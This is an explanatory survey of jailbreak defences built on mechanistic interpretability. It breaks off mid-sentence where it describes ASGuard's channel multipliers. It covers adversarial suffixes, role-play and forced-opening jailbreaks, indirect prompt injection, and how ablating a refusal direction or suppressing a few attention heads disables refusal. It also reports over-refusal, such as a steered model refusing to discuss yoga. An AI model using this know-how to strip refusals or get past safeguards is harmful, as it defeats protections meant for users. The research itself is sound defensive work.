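# Redesigning language model modules with mechanistic insight to resist adversarial attacks

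## The parts of a language model and the attacks on it

Developers train chat models to refuse certain requests, and attackers look for wording that gets past the refusal. An adversarial input is text that someone writes or computes to make a model behave in a way its developer tried to prevent. Many defences filter the model's inputs or outputs. Others change the model itself. Researchers run a model on attacks, find what the attacks change in its internal computation, and alter the model at that point. They may weaken one component, change how the model combines words, attach a small corrective module, or retrain the model while disabling the signal that attacks target.

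The first half of that work falls under mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to reverse-engineer a trained network. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (Bereska and Gavves, 2024) describes the field's aim as a complete specification of what a network computes, possibly as explicit as pseudocode. A defender needs much less, only to know which component or internal signal an attack disturbs and to have some way of changing it.

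### One request through a transformer

When a user sends a harmless request such as "How do I sharpen a kitchen knife?", software first splits it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It also wraps the request in a chat template, a fixed set of extra tokens that mark where the user's turn ends and the assistant's begins. The tokens then enter a decoder-only transformer, a network in which each token can draw on earlier tokens but not later ones. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) treats this as the standard design behind GPT, Gemini and Claude, though it notes that OpenAI has not disclosed the architecture of GPT-4 or GPT-5.

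Each token receives a vector from a lookup table, its embedding. In a large model the vector has thousands of entries. It is the starting state of the token's residual stream, the running vector to which every layer adds its output. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, write one layer as two additions, where xᵢ is the vector of the token at position i:

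x̃ᵢ = xᵢ + Attn(x₁, …, xᵢ)

xᵢ (next layer) = x̃ᵢ + MLP(x̃ᵢ)

The attention part, Attn, reads the token's own vector and those of earlier tokens, while the feed-forward part, MLP, reads only the token's own vector. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) points out that this makes the residual stream the only channel through which components in different layers and positions communicate. An attack anywhere in the prompt can affect the answer only through what it causes components to write to the residual stream, which is why defenders examine that stream first.

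Attention consists of many attention heads working in parallel, and a head has two jobs with separate weights for each. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, set them out as follows. To settle where to look, the head turns the current token's vector into a query qᵢ and every available vector into a key kⱼ, and compares them:

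aᵢⱼ = softmax over j of (qᵢ · kⱼ / √d)

Here d is the size of the head, and softmax turns the scores into positive shares that add up to one. To settle what to copy, the head passes each vector xⱼ through two further matrices, V and O, and writes the weighted sum into the current token's stream:

head output = Σⱼ aᵢⱼ O V xⱼ

For example, at the last template token, a head might put 0.8 of its attention on "knife" and spread the rest over the other tokens. Its output is then mostly a transformed copy of what the "knife" vector holds by that layer. Because the heads' outputs are added together, a researcher can multiply one head's output by 0.5 or 0 without changing the others in that layer.

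The feed-forward layer multiplies the vector by one matrix, applies a simple non-linear function to each resulting number, and multiplies the results by a second matrix. Ferrando and colleagues describe an established interpretation of this as a lookup, in which each intermediate number, or neuron, measures how well the vector matches some pattern, and a strong match adds that neuron's fixed vector to the stream.

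After the last layer, an unembedding matrix converts the final token's vector into one score for every token in the vocabulary. These scores are the logits. Softmax turns them into probabilities, the software picks a token, appends it to the text and runs the whole computation again. The answer therefore grows one token at a time, and its first words become input for everything that follows. (The equations leave out position information and layer normalisation, a rescaling step before each block.)

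Single neurons often do not stand for single concepts. Bereska and Gavves give the example of a neuron that responds to pictures of both cats and cars. The leading explanation, the superposition hypothesis, is that networks represent more features than they have neurons by giving each feature its own direction, a particular combination of entries in the vector. The number of almost perpendicular directions that fit in a space of n dimensions grows exponentially with n. Because these directions are not exactly perpendicular, features interfere a little, and a defence that pushes hard along one direction may also shift other features.

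### Weights, fine-tuning and adapters

A model's weights are the matrices it applies to vectors called activations. The weights stay fixed between requests, while the activations are computed anew for each one. A defender can therefore change the activations while the model runs or change the weights beforehand. Fine-tuning changes the weights by continuing training on new examples, and full fine-tuning adjusts every weight.

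That is expensive in a large model, and many defences use a cheaper method. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, freeze the original matrix W₀ and train two small matrices whose product they add to it:

h = W₀x + BAx

When W₀ has d rows and k columns, B has d rows and r columns and A has r rows and k columns, where the rank r is far smaller than d or k. For a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096, full fine-tuning adjusts about 16.8 million numbers, while a low-rank adapter of rank 8 adjusts 65,536, or 0.4 per cent as many. B starts at zero, so the adapted model initially behaves exactly like the original. On GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, the method cut the memory needed for training from 1.2 terabytes to 350 gigabytes and the file stored for each variant from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes.

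Hu and colleagues adapted only the attention matrices. Later papers, such as *BaLoRA* (2026), describe putting an adapter on every linear layer. After training, an engineer can add BA to W₀ so that the model runs as fast as before, but then the adapter acts on every prompt, hostile or not. Keeping the adapter separate slows the model somewhat but allows for a gate, a value that controls whether, or how strongly, the adapter acts on each input.

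### Kinds of adversarial input

Attacks on language software predate chatbots. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, traces demonstrations against the linear classifiers in spam filters back to 2004. The typical word-level attack on a text classifier replaces a few words with near-synonyms, so that the classifier returns a different label although the meaning stays the same to a reader. Attacking text this way is harder than attacking images, because a word can't be changed by an imperceptible amount as a pixel can.

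Jailbreaks, which emerged with chat models, are adversarial inputs that get a model to answer a harmful request it would normally refuse. Attackers find some jailbreaks with a program that searches for a string of tokens, often a suffix to the request, that makes the model likely to begin its response with an agreeing word. If the program has access to the model's weights, it can use gradients to estimate how each change of token would shift the output. Other versions search at random. Attackers can also constrain the search, for example by requiring the string to resemble ordinary language.

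People write other jailbreaks by hand, and NIST groups these by the weakness they exploit. In role-play, the user asks the model to speak as a character without rules. In a forced opening, the user gets the model to begin its answer with words of agreement, which make a refusal unlikely to follow. Someone running the model on their own machine can write those words into the answer directly. Both attacks exploit the conflict between the model's training to follow instructions and its training to refuse. Rephrasing puts the request into a form that the model understands but that safety training rarely covered, such as a less common language, a cipher or a sensitive word cut into pieces. In many-turn attacks, the user starts with innocent questions and moves toward the harmful request in small steps. NIST's example is Crescendo, a manual attack that its inventors later automated with a second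 language model.

In prompt injection, a third party usually hides instructions in material that the model was only meant to process, such as a web page or an email, and the person harmed is often the user. NIST calls this *indirect* prompt injection, because it also uses "prompt injection" for instructions that users type themselves. The attack works because instructions and data reach the model in a single stream of tokens. A defence that strengthens refusal may not help much, because an injected instruction, such as one to forward an email, can look harmless.

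Attackers also differ in what they know and what they can change. In a white-box attack they know the system fully, including its weights. In a black-box attack they can do little more than send prompts and read answers, and grey-box attacks fall between the two. Keeping the weights secret protects a model only partly, because suffixes computed on an open model can also work on closed ones. The strictest white-box tests use adaptive attacks, which testers design using knowledge of the defence. An attacker who can edit the weights can delete an added module or train the refusals away, so a model that resists hostile text may not resist tampering.

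### Finding a direction, adding it and removing it

Refusal supplies the standard example of an internal signal that a defender might protect. Arditi and colleagues ran 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions through each of 13 open chat models. They recorded the residual stream at the template tokens after the instruction, where the model has read the whole request and has not yet begun to answer. At each layer and position they averaged the vectors of each group and subtracted:

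r = (mean of x over harmful requests) − (mean of x over harmless requests)

This method, called difference in means, subtracts the harmless average from the harmful one, which cancels out whatever the two groups have in common, such as the chat format. Suppose vectors had only three entries, with a harmful average of (4, 5, 1) and a harmless average of (1, 1, 1). The difference is r = (3, 4, 0), and dividing it by its length, 5, gives the unit vector r̂ = (0.6, 0.8, 0). The researchers kept the candidate vector that best controlled refusal on separate validation requests, and this vector is the refusal direction.

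The choice of which groups of prompts to compare determines what the direction captures. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) compares prompts that the model refused with prompts it did not refuse. Comparing harmful with harmless requests instead can capture the presence of a dangerous subject along with refusal.

With the direction in hand, two operations are possible on any activation h. The first adds it, with a strength α:

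h′ = h + αr

The second, ablation, removes whatever part of h lies along it:

h′ = h − (r̂ · h) r̂

For h = (2, 1, 2) and r̂ = (0.6, 0.8, 0), the projection r̂ · h is 1.2 + 0.8 + 0 = 2. Subtracting 2r̂ = (1.2, 1.6, 0) from h leaves (0.8, −0.6, 2). This new vector has no component along r̂, since its projection is 0.48 − 0.48 = 0. The third entry is unchanged because r̂ is 0 there.

Across the 13 models (1.8 to 72 billion parameters), ablating the direction largely stopped refusals of harmful requests, and adding it caused refusals of harmless ones. Optimised suffixes also weakened the signal along this direction, which made it an obvious target for defenders to reinforce.

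Ablation sets the projection to zero, which is not necessarily a neutral value. In the three-entry example, the harmless average has a projection of 1.4. *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024) argues that nothing guarantees the ablated vector will be meaningful, and reports that one model, Hermes Eagle RWKV v5, produced nonsense after ablation. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) disputes that a single direction fully explains refusal, and extracts a separate direction from each of its evaluation sets. If so, a defence that guards one direction protects only part of what makes a model refuse.

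### Testing what causes what

A signal inside a language model can differ between two groups of prompts without influencing the answer. For example, a probe, which is a small classifier trained on the model's internal activations, may detect a topic that later layers never use. To show that a signal influences the answer, researchers have to change the signal and check whether the answer changes.

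The simplest intervention is to ablate a whole component. Researchers replace a head's output with zeros, or with its average over many prompts, and see which behaviour breaks. This test is imprecise because one output carries many kinds of information at once. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, recommend copying activations between two runs instead. In their example, the researcher runs the prompt "The Louvre is in" and saves the activations, then runs "The Colosseum is in" and replaces one component's output with the saved one. If this makes "Paris" more likely and "Rome" less likely, that component carries information about the landmark. The language and sentence form are the same in both runs, so they cannot explain the change.

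To study a jailbreak, one can run the model on the same harmful request with and without an adversarial suffix. Copying a head's output from the run without the suffix into the run with it tests whether that output is sufficient to restore the refusal. Heimersheim and Nanda call this denoising. Copying in the opposite direction, which they call noising, tests whether the intact output is necessary for the refusal. The two tests can give different results. If a refusal needs two heads together, restoring only one doesn't bring it back, but corrupting either one breaks it. If each head is enough by itself, restoring one brings the refusal back, but corrupting one leaves it intact.

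Real models contain spare parts of this second kind. When researchers disable some heads, others that were inactive partly compensate. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a measurement in which these replacements restored about 70 per cent of the lost effect. A defender who weakens the head that an attack exploits therefore has to check whether another head now performs the same function.

Patching can help identify a circuit, the subset of components and connections that accounts for a given behaviour. A circuit that explains the behaviour on the prompts used to find it may not do so on others. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023), which tested models of up to 6 billion parameters, found that different metrics and methods of corrupting the prompt could lead to different conclusions about which parts matter. A claim to have located a vulnerability is therefore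 stronger when it holds across several metrics and corruption methods.

### Attack success and over-refusal

The usual score for a defence is the attack success rate, the share of attacked requests that yield output judged harmful. It means little without the rate for the same requests without an attack. In Arditi and colleagues' comparison on HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests, Llama-2 7B complied with 0.0 per cent of plain requests and 34.5 per cent of requests with a suffix optimised for each one. For Qwen 7B, the figures were 7.0 and 79.5 per cent.

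The score also depends on the judge. A simple judge searches the answer for stock refusal phrases such as "I'm sorry", so it counts gibberish as a successful attack. Arditi and colleagues therefore added a second model that classifies whether the answer is unsafe.

Even with a perfect judge, a model that refuses every prompt gets the best possible attack success rate, 0 per cent, because it never produces harmful output. Measuring over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests, often ones that resemble harmful ones, reveals the problem, since this model's rate would be 100 per cent. Actual models can move part of the way towards this extreme. When Arditi and colleagues added the refusal direction to Gemma 7B and asked for three health benefits of yoga, the model refused on the ground that yoga can be dangerous.

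## What attacks change inside the model

Adversarial prompts can be strings of random-looking characters, role-play scripts or polite appeals to authority. Several groups have measured how attacks affect the refusal direction, and they found that very different attacks push the model's activations the same way. A defender may therefore not need a separate repair for every kind of attack. Researchers disagree about how much of the safety signal survives an attack and about what the refusal direction represents, and the choice of repair depends on both.

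### Different attacks, one direction

Arditi and colleagues showed that a single direction controls refusal in 13 open chat models, then examined how an adversarial suffix affects that direction in the smallest of them, Qwen 1.8B. They used one suffix that worked on this model and ran 128 harmful requests three ways: as written, with the adversarial suffix, and with a random suffix of the same length to control for the effect of adding any text. At each layer they measured the cosine similarity between the last token's activation and the refusal direction. Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular. The similarity stayed high with the random suffix but dropped to about the level of harmless requests with the adversarial one.

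Arditi and colleagues then looked for the components behind the drop. They measured each attention head's direct contribution to refusal by projecting its output onto the refusal direction, and examined the eight heads that contributed most on harmful requests. Under the adversarial suffix, these heads contributed far less, and their attention moved from the harmful request to the suffix. They describe this analysis as preliminary because it covers one model and one suffix.

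Coalson and Hong (2026), in *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*, compared six attacks on 200 harmful requests. Two search automatically for text that makes compliance likely, and a third uses another language model to revise the prompt after each failure. The others are hand-written templates, persuasive rephrasings and a method that reorders the words of the request. Averaged over layers, all six attacks lowered the cosine similarity between the model's activations and the refusal direction, relative to the plain requests. The largest fall was 83 per cent. Coalson and Hong say the attacks reduce the activation "in most cases".

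A lower activation does not guarantee a successful attack. AutoDAN, one of the two search methods, succeeded on 89.5 per cent of requests against Gemma-2-2B and on none against Llama-3-8B. To connect suppression with success, one has to look at the prompts that worked, as Yu, Do and colleagues (2025), in *Robust LLM Safeguarding via Refusal Feature Adversarial Training*, did. They ran four attacks on 400 harmful requests against Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B, and kept only the successes. For each attack they computed the average shift it caused at every layer:

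shift = (mean activation of attacked requests) − (mean activation of the same requests, plain)

All four shifts aligned far more closely with the reverse of the refusal direction than with a random direction. To test whether the shift mattered, the researchers intervened while the model processed successful attacks, resetting each activation's component along the refusal direction to its average value for the plain harmful requests. All four attacks lost most of their effect, and the researchers saw no decline in text quality.

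This result shows that restoring the refusal direction is enough to stop the attacks. It is weaker evidence that the attacks work only by suppressing that direction. Adding the direction makes a model refuse even harmless requests, so restoring it might also block an attack that worked in some other way. A defender who accepts the single-direction account could restore the direction while the model runs, or train the model to refuse when the direction is missing.

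An attack can also leave traces unrelated to refusal. In *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace*, Kadali and Papalexakis (2026) trained small classifiers to tell jailbreak prompts from harmless ones using the activations of individual layers. They found similar patterns in chat models, in base models that had never learned to refuse, in a Llama model stripped of its refusals and in Mamba, a network built without attention. Where a model has no refusal training, the difference can't come from suppressed refusal and may instead reflect the subject of the request or the unusual form of the prompt. Kadali and Papalexakis warn that a layer that separates the two kinds of prompt well does not necessarily cause the jailbreak.

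### Tracing the signal back to individual heads

In *Robust Harmful Features Under Jailbreak Attacks*, Yin, Han and Li (2026) noticed that attacks suppress the refusal signal unevenly. Even when an attack succeeded, the middle layers still showed considerable activity along the refusal direction. The researchers wanted to know which attention heads were suppressed and which maintained the signal.

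They started from the layer where the refusal direction worked best, layer 12 in Llama-3-8B and layer 14 in Llama-2-7B, counting from 0. To find the earlier heads that feed it, they used a basic property of matrices. Suppose a head multiplies its input x by a matrix W, which stands for the product OV. The extent to which the output points along a direction r is then

(Wx) · r = x · (Wᵀr)

where Wᵀ is W with its rows and columns swapped. One can therefore carry r backwards through the head and compare it with the input. For example, let W have the rows (1, 0) and (2, 1), with x = (2, 1) and r = (0.6, 0.8). The output Wx is (2, 5), and its product with r is 1.2 + 4 = 5.2. Carrying r backwards gives Wᵀr = (2.2, 0.8), and its product with x is 4.4 + 0.8 = 5.2 again.

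Yin and colleagues applied this one layer at a time, in two steps for each head:

rᵥ = Oᵀr

r (previous layer) = sum over heads of Vᵀrᵥ

The vector rᵥ is the refusal direction expressed in the head's own, smaller space. The sum gives the direction to look for one layer earlier, and the procedure repeats down to layer 0. Each head then gets a score for each prompt. The score is the product of rᵥ with what the head has gathered at the end of the instruction, before the matrix O is applied:

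s = (Σⱼ aᵢⱼ V xⱼ) · rᵥ

By this estimate, a high score means that the head pushes the model towards refusal. The estimate leaves out the feed-forward layers, which are not linear, and the normalisation steps. As written, the sum also includes only paths that pass through a head at every layer, so it omits the direct path, in which a head's output stays in the residual stream until layer 12. The scores are therefore best used to choose candidates for a causal test.

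### Sorting heads by overlap

The researchers collected scores on three sets of prompts: harmless instructions, harmful requests that the model refused, and successful attacks on those same harmful requests. For each head they estimated a smooth distribution of scores on each set and measured how much two distributions overlap:

overlap = ∫ min(p₁(s), p₂(s)) ds

The overlap is 1 when the distributions are identical and 0 when they share no values. Suppose 10, 30 and 60 per cent of a head's scores fall in the low, middle and high ranges on plain harmful requests, and 70, 20 and 10 per cent do under attack. The overlap is the sum of the smaller share in each range, which is 10 + 20 + 10 = 40 per cent, or 0.4.

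The sorting has two stages, each with an overlap threshold of 0.5. The first keeps heads whose scores on harmful and harmless prompts overlap less than this, which leaves heads that respond to harmful requests in particular. The second compares the remaining heads' scores on harmful requests with their scores on attacked versions of those requests. Heads with a high overlap behave much the same with or without the attack. For heads with a low overlap, Yin and colleagues check whether the average score rose or fell under attack, after scaling it by the head's mean and spread on harmless prompts. If it fell, the head is one of the suppressed heads, which they call adversarially compromised. The persistent heads, which they call safety-aligned, are those whose average rose, so the attack strengthens their response.

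Of the 416 heads the researchers examined in Llama-3-8B, 21 were suppressed, 17 were persistent and 80 were stable. Of the 480 in Llama-2-7B, 20 were suppressed, 19 were persistent and 43 were stable. More than 60 per cent of the suppressed heads were in layers 0 to 3, while the persistent heads were mostly in layers 5 to 12.

The locations of the suppressed and persistent heads are more informative than their numbers, which depend heavily on the threshold. Llama-3-8B has 7 suppressed and 8 persistent heads at a threshold of 0.4, but 45 and 51 at 0.6. Yin and colleagues report that their main conclusions hold across this range, but a defender looking for heads to repair would get very different lists at 0.4 and 0.6.

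### What happens when researchers suppress a few heads

Yin and colleagues tested whether the fall in some heads' scores under attack causes the jailbreak or only accompanies it. They took plain harmful requests, which the models almost always refused, and artificially pushed the suppressed heads away from refusal. Altering 8 heads raised attack success from about 0 to 95.0 per cent on Llama-3-8B and to 81.6 per cent on Llama-2-7B. Altering all the suppressed heads raised it to 99.5 and 83.7 per cent. Altering an equal number of random heads in the same way produced only 4.0 per cent on Llama-3-8B and 10.2 per cent on Llama-2-7B, so general damage to the model does not explain the result.

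The test shows that suppressing these heads is enough to disable refusal. Yin and colleagues do not claim that real attacks work only this way. To establish that, it would also help to restore the same heads during a real attack and see whether the refusal returns.

The larger Llama-3-70B was less dependent on a few heads. Altering 8 heads gave an attack success rate of about 7 per cent, barely above the 6 per cent without any intervention. Altering about 40 heads raised the rate to 97 per cent in a test with 50 requests. Either refusal is spread over more heads in the larger model, or the method identifies them less precisely because it had only 40 successful attacks to learn from.

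If a few early heads are the weak point, the natural repair is to change only those heads, either by rescaling them or by changing how much attention they can give to the attacker's text. The second option makes sense because the suppression comes from the words the attack added. A head's score is a weighted sum over tokens, so Yin and colleagues could split it into the part due to the original request and the part due to the added words. They measured both parts in standard deviations of the head's response on harmless prompts. The request's words had almost the same effect on suppressed and persistent heads, with medians within 0.15 of zero. The added words lowered the suppressed heads' scores by about 1.5 and raised the persistent heads' by about 1.5. This agrees with the earlier finding on Qwen 1.8B that the attack takes effect through the tokens it adds.

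### How much of the signal survives

Yin and colleagues conclude from the persistent heads that models keep "robust harmful features", internal signals of a harmful request that attacks bypass without erasing. The measurements support a weaker version of this claim. If the full claim is right, a defender only has to use the existing signals and does not need to rebuild anything.

From about 10,000 attack prompts, the researchers kept only those where the model refused the plain request but complied with the attacked version. This left 378 pairs of plain and attacked requests for Llama-2-7B and 176 for Llama-3-8B. The filter is reasonable, since a failed attack can't show what a successful one does. But the remaining prompts may come disproportionately from whichever attack methods worked on that model, and a head's distribution estimated from 176 prompts is rough.

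The signal in the middle layers also became weaker. Yin and colleagues averaged the absolute activation of heads in these layers under three conditions:

| Model | Attack pairs | Plain harmful request | Successful attack | Attack, with persistent heads suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 378 | 0.397 | 0.222 | 0.181 |
| Llama-3-8B | 176 | 0.0086 | 0.0062 | 0.0053 |
| Llama-3-70B | 40 | 0.0045 | 0.0040 | 0.0034 |

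Attacks reduced the average by 44 per cent on Llama-2-7B, 28 per cent on Llama-3-8B and 11 per cent on Llama-3-70B. The absolute values are not comparable between models. Suppressing the persistent heads lowered the remaining activity by a further 18, 14 and 15 per cent respectively, so these heads contribute to it, but more than four fifths of it remains without them.

Another weakness of averaging absolute values is that a head pushing strongly against refusal counts the same as one pushing strongly towards it. Attacks tend to polarise the heads, so some of the remaining activity could be helping the attack. The comparison also lacks a figure for harmless requests, which would show how much of the 0.222 is ordinary background activity.

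The split between tokens also casts doubt on the name. If the persistent heads respond mainly to the words the attack added, they may be detecting the attack's style rather than the harm in the request. The sorting makes this more likely, because it selects heads whose response rises when the attack is added. Harmless requests written in the same attack style would help distinguish the two explanations, but the three sets used for sorting did not include any.

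The general idea that some usable signal survives has better support. Yin and colleagues built a detector that reads a broader set of heads, and it recognised many harmful requests that got past the model's own refusals. Overall, successful attacks seem to weaken the signal considerably without removing it, which would favour adding a module that reads what is left and acts on it.

### Several directions instead of one

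All the measurements so far describe refusal with a single vector. They use difference in means, which yields one vector even if the model represents refusal with several.

Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, instead used gradient descent to search for directions. They kept the model fixed and adjusted a candidate vector until it met three conditions. Adding the vector should make the model refuse harmless requests, removing it should make the model answer harmful ones, and removing it should leave answers to harmless requests unchanged, a condition the simpler method does not impose.

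Removing the resulting directions had fewer side effects. Gemma 2 9B scores 61.1 on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common misconceptions. Removing the difference-in-means direction lowers the score to 52.8, while removing the optimised direction lowers it to 56.7. Over seven models, removing the optimised direction caused about 40 per cent less damage on average. The difference-in-means direction seems to carry information besides refusal, so a defence that holds it at a fixed value could disturb other behaviour.

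Wollschläger and colleagues then looked for whole regions in which every direction controls refusal. They found cones, defined by a set of perpendicular vectors b₁ to b_N:

r = λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λ_N b_N, with every λ at least 0 and not all of them 0

With two such vectors, (1, 0) and (0, 1), the cone is the upper right quarter of the plane. The vector (0.6, 0.8) lies inside it, as do infinitely many others. The weights cannot be negative, because reversing a direction could work against refusal.

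Two refusal directions, b₁ and b₂, can be perpendicular and still depend on each other. Removing b₁ in an early layer changes what later layers receive, and they may then write less along b₂. A model with several refusal directions therefore doesn't necessarily have a backup when an attack removes one. Wollschläger and colleagues propose a stricter standard, representational independence, under which two directions are independent only if intervening on one leaves the other unaffected throughout the network. They report finding several refusal directions that meet this standard.

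In practice, these extra directions do little to protect existing models. When Coalson and Hong removed only the difference-in-means direction from four models, attack success rose sharply in each. Under the cone account, guarding one direction is therefore not enough. A developer would have to train the model so that each direction can produce a refusal by itself, which is the aim of Coalson and Hong's fail-closed training.

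Their measurements on a Llama-3-8B trained in this way suggest why the training might help. Attacks suppressed the model's refusal directions unevenly. Optimised suffixes suppressed the first five by 10 to 15 per cent each. AutoDAN and the attack that revises prompts with a second model suppressed the first two by 53 to 58 per cent and the next three by 25 to 45 per cent. An attacker would have to suppress all the directions at once, which these attacks did not do, although they were not designed to.

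*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* gives a reason not to give too much weight to the number of refusal directions. It covers 11 categories of refusal, including refusals of requests that break a safety policy, exceed the model's abilities or are too vague. The directions for the safety categories resembled one another more than they resembled the rest. Yet adding any of the 11 directions produced much the same trade-off between refusing harmful requests and refusing harmless ones. The paper's explanation is that the categories share a core set of features, while other features affect the style of the refusal. If that is right, a defence would have to protect the shared core, and guarding each category separately would add little.

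### Recognising harm and deciding to refuse

When a model refuses a request, it may be doing two things, detecting that the request is harmful and declining to answer. Comparing harmful with harmless requests does not separate the two, because the model usually refuses the harmful ones. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) separates them by studying harmful requests that the model answers and harmless requests that it refuses.

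They examined Llama-2-7B, Llama-3-8B and Qwen2-7B at two points in the prompt, the last token of the user's request and the last token of the chat template that follows it. At each point they computed two averages, one over refused harmful requests and one over answered harmless requests. They then placed each wrongly handled case by comparing its activation h with both averages:

score = cos(h, mean of refused harmful) − cos(h, mean of answered harmless)

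A positive score groups a request with the refused harmful requests. At the end of the request, scores were mostly positive for harmful requests that the model went on to answer, and negative for harmless requests that it went on to refuse, so the activations there separated requests by harm regardless of the model's response. At the end of the template, the pattern reversed, and the activations separated requests by whether the model refused them. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the model detects harm first and forms its refusal while processing the template.

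A causal test of the distinction used a harmless question about how to "kill the lights" in a room, followed by a second question asking whether the prompt could cause harm. The model normally answers no. Adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer to yes, as though the model now classified the request as dangerous. Adding the refusal direction left the answer at no. This second result is less convincing, because a refusal can also begin with "No" and the answer might therefore be a refusal rather than a judgement about harm.

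Some jailbreaks lowered the refusal signal without fully reversing the harmfulness signal, which may resolve a conflict in the earlier literature. Arditi and colleagues found that a suffix suppressed the refusal direction, but noted that Zou and colleagues had reported in 2023 that suffixes hardly changed the model's representation of harm. Both findings can be true if the two groups measured different things. The distinction might also explain part of what Yin and colleagues observed, since a direction computed from harmful and harmless requests could combine a harmfulness component that persists under attack with a refusal component that the attack suppresses. Nobody has shown that the persistent heads carry the harmfulness component and the suppressed heads carry the refusal component.

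On this account, the model often recognizes harm, but that recognition fails to trigger a refusal. A suitable redesign would read the harmfulness signal directly and make the model refuse when the signal is strong. Zhao and colleagues built such a guard and found that the signal also survived fine-tuning intended to make the model accept harmful requests. Their result is limited to certain jailbreaks, so other attacks may still disguise the harm, and the guard would be less useful against those. The guard would also have to cover several kinds of harm, because the harmfulness direction differed more between risk categories than the refusal direction did.

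### Superposition as a deeper cause

In all the accounts above, the weakness lies in the refusal mechanism. If superposition is the cause, the weakness lies in how networks store features in general. Features in superposition have slightly overlapping directions, which an attacker can exploit. Suppose 100 unrelated features each overlap with the refusal direction by −0.05. Raising each feature by 0.2 changes the reading along the refusal direction by 100 × 0.2 × (−0.05) = −1, even though each individual change is small.

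Elhage and colleagues (2022) tested this idea in *Toy Models of Superposition*, using very small networks in which they could control how many features shared the available space. As superposition set in, the networks became more than three times as vulnerable to small adversarial changes in their input. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) found that changing the amount of superposition in toy networks changed their robustness, and that training the networks to resist attacks reduced superposition. This training also reduced superposition in ResNet18, an image classifier.

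A developer who accepted this account would try to reduce interference throughout the model, perhaps by giving features more dimensions or by using adversarial training to push them apart. Repairing one head or one direction would leave thousands of other overlaps that an attacker could exploit. But the tests used toy networks and images, where the attacker makes many tiny numerical changes to the input. Optimised suffixes might work in a similar way, since they are often meaningless to a reader. A role-play script in ordinary English is harder to explain this way, because what it says is clearly relevant to whether the model should comply.

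## Rescaling the attention heads that attacks exploit

The smallest repair to a language model leaves its structure alone and changes only how strongly a few attention heads act. The suppressed heads that Yin and colleagues identified push the model towards refusal until an attack weakens them. A defender would want to strengthen those heads and weaken any that help an attack succeed.

*Detecting and Understanding Vulnerabilities in Language Models via Mechanistic Interpretability* (García-Carrasco, Maté and Trujillo, 2024), an early attempt to locate a vulnerable head, studied how GPT-2 Small completes three-letter acronyms, a harmless task. Activation patching showed that three of the model's 144 heads were mostly responsible for the completions. A gradient search then found 1,000 cases in which changing the third word made the model predict the wrong letter. Words beginning with A or S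 were heavily over-represented among them. The researchers projected each head's output onto the directions that raise each letter's score, and found that head 10 in layer 10 contributed most to the errors and tended to favour the letter Q. They left the repair to future work.

In *ASGUARD*, Park, Park and Kang (2025) use a method called ASGuard (Activation-Scaling Guard) to try to repair models' weakness to a jailbreak that rephrases a harmful request as a question about the past. Ordinary training can already reduce this weakness. *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?* (2024) describes fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo on 394 past-tense requests paired with refusals, mixed with normal conversations. When refusals made up 2 per cent of the mix, the attack succeeded on 24 per cent of requests and the model refused 6 per cent of harmless but borderline requests. A larger share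 of refusals made the model refuse more harmless requests. Park and colleagues hoped to improve this trade-off by changing only the attention heads responsible for the weakness.

### Finding the heads

They started with 100 harmful requests and generated 20 rephrasings of each in the past and present tenses. GPT-4.1 rated the answers from 1 to 10, and only a 10 counted as a successful attack. From these they collected successful pairs, in which the model refused the present-tense version but answered the past-tense one, and failed pairs, in which it refused both.

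For each kind of pair, they built a circuit with a method called edge attribution patching with integrated gradients. An edge is a connection through which one component's output reaches a later component. Patching each edge separately would take a run of the model per edge, so the method estimates the effects from gradients:

score(u → v) = (z_u − z′_u) · (1/m) Σₖ gₖ

Here z_u is the output of component u on the past-tense prompt and z′_u is its output on the present-tense prompt. L measures how far the model's predictions have moved, and gₖ is the gradient of L with respect to the input of component v. The method computes this gradient at m evenly spaced points between the two runs and averages the results.

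A simple example shows why the method averages the gradient. Suppose L = x² and x moves from 0 to 2. The gradient, 2x, is 0 at the start, so using that value alone would give a predicted change of 0. The average gradient along the path is 2, and multiplying it by the distance of 2 gives the true change, 4.

Park and colleagues used 100 points, kept the 5,000 highest-scoring edges and then removed the weaker ones. They repeated this with five wordings of the refusal. All the feed-forward layers appeared in the circuits for both kinds of pair, but some attention heads appeared only in the circuits for successful attacks. They classed these heads as vulnerable and found 11 in Llama-3.1-8B (about 1 per cent of its 1,024 heads), 7 in Qwen2.5-7B, 9 in Gemma-2-9B and 10 in OLMo-2-7B.

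The comparison changes the answer as well as the tense, because each prompt in a circuit run comes with an answer. In successful pairs, the past-tense prompt has a harmful answer and the present-tense prompt has a refusal, while in failed pairs both answers are refusals. A head could therefore be on the list because it helps write the harmful answer rather than because it responds to the past tense.

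Park and colleagues interpret the heads as tense detectors whose signal leads the model to treat the request as a historical question. To check this, they trained a probe on each vulnerable head in Llama. The best two distinguished past from present tense with 76.6 and 73.4 per cent accuracy, but some others did worse than chance. Acting only on the heads most responsive to tense also worked less well than acting on the whole list. The list probably contains some heads that track tense and others that contribute in a different way.

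Ablation gives more direct evidence that the heads matter. Setting their outputs to zero lowered attack success by 4 to 13 percentage points, depending on the model, while removing random heads lowered it by 1 or 2. Most of the attacks still worked, so Park and colleagues looked for a finer adjustment.

### One multiplier per channel

Before a head writes to the residual stream, it gathers a short vector from the tokens it attends to. In the notation used earlier, this vector is c = Σⱼ aᵢⱼ V xⱼ, and its entries are the head's channels. Llama-3.1-8B has 128 channels per head. ASGuard gives each channel its own multiplier:

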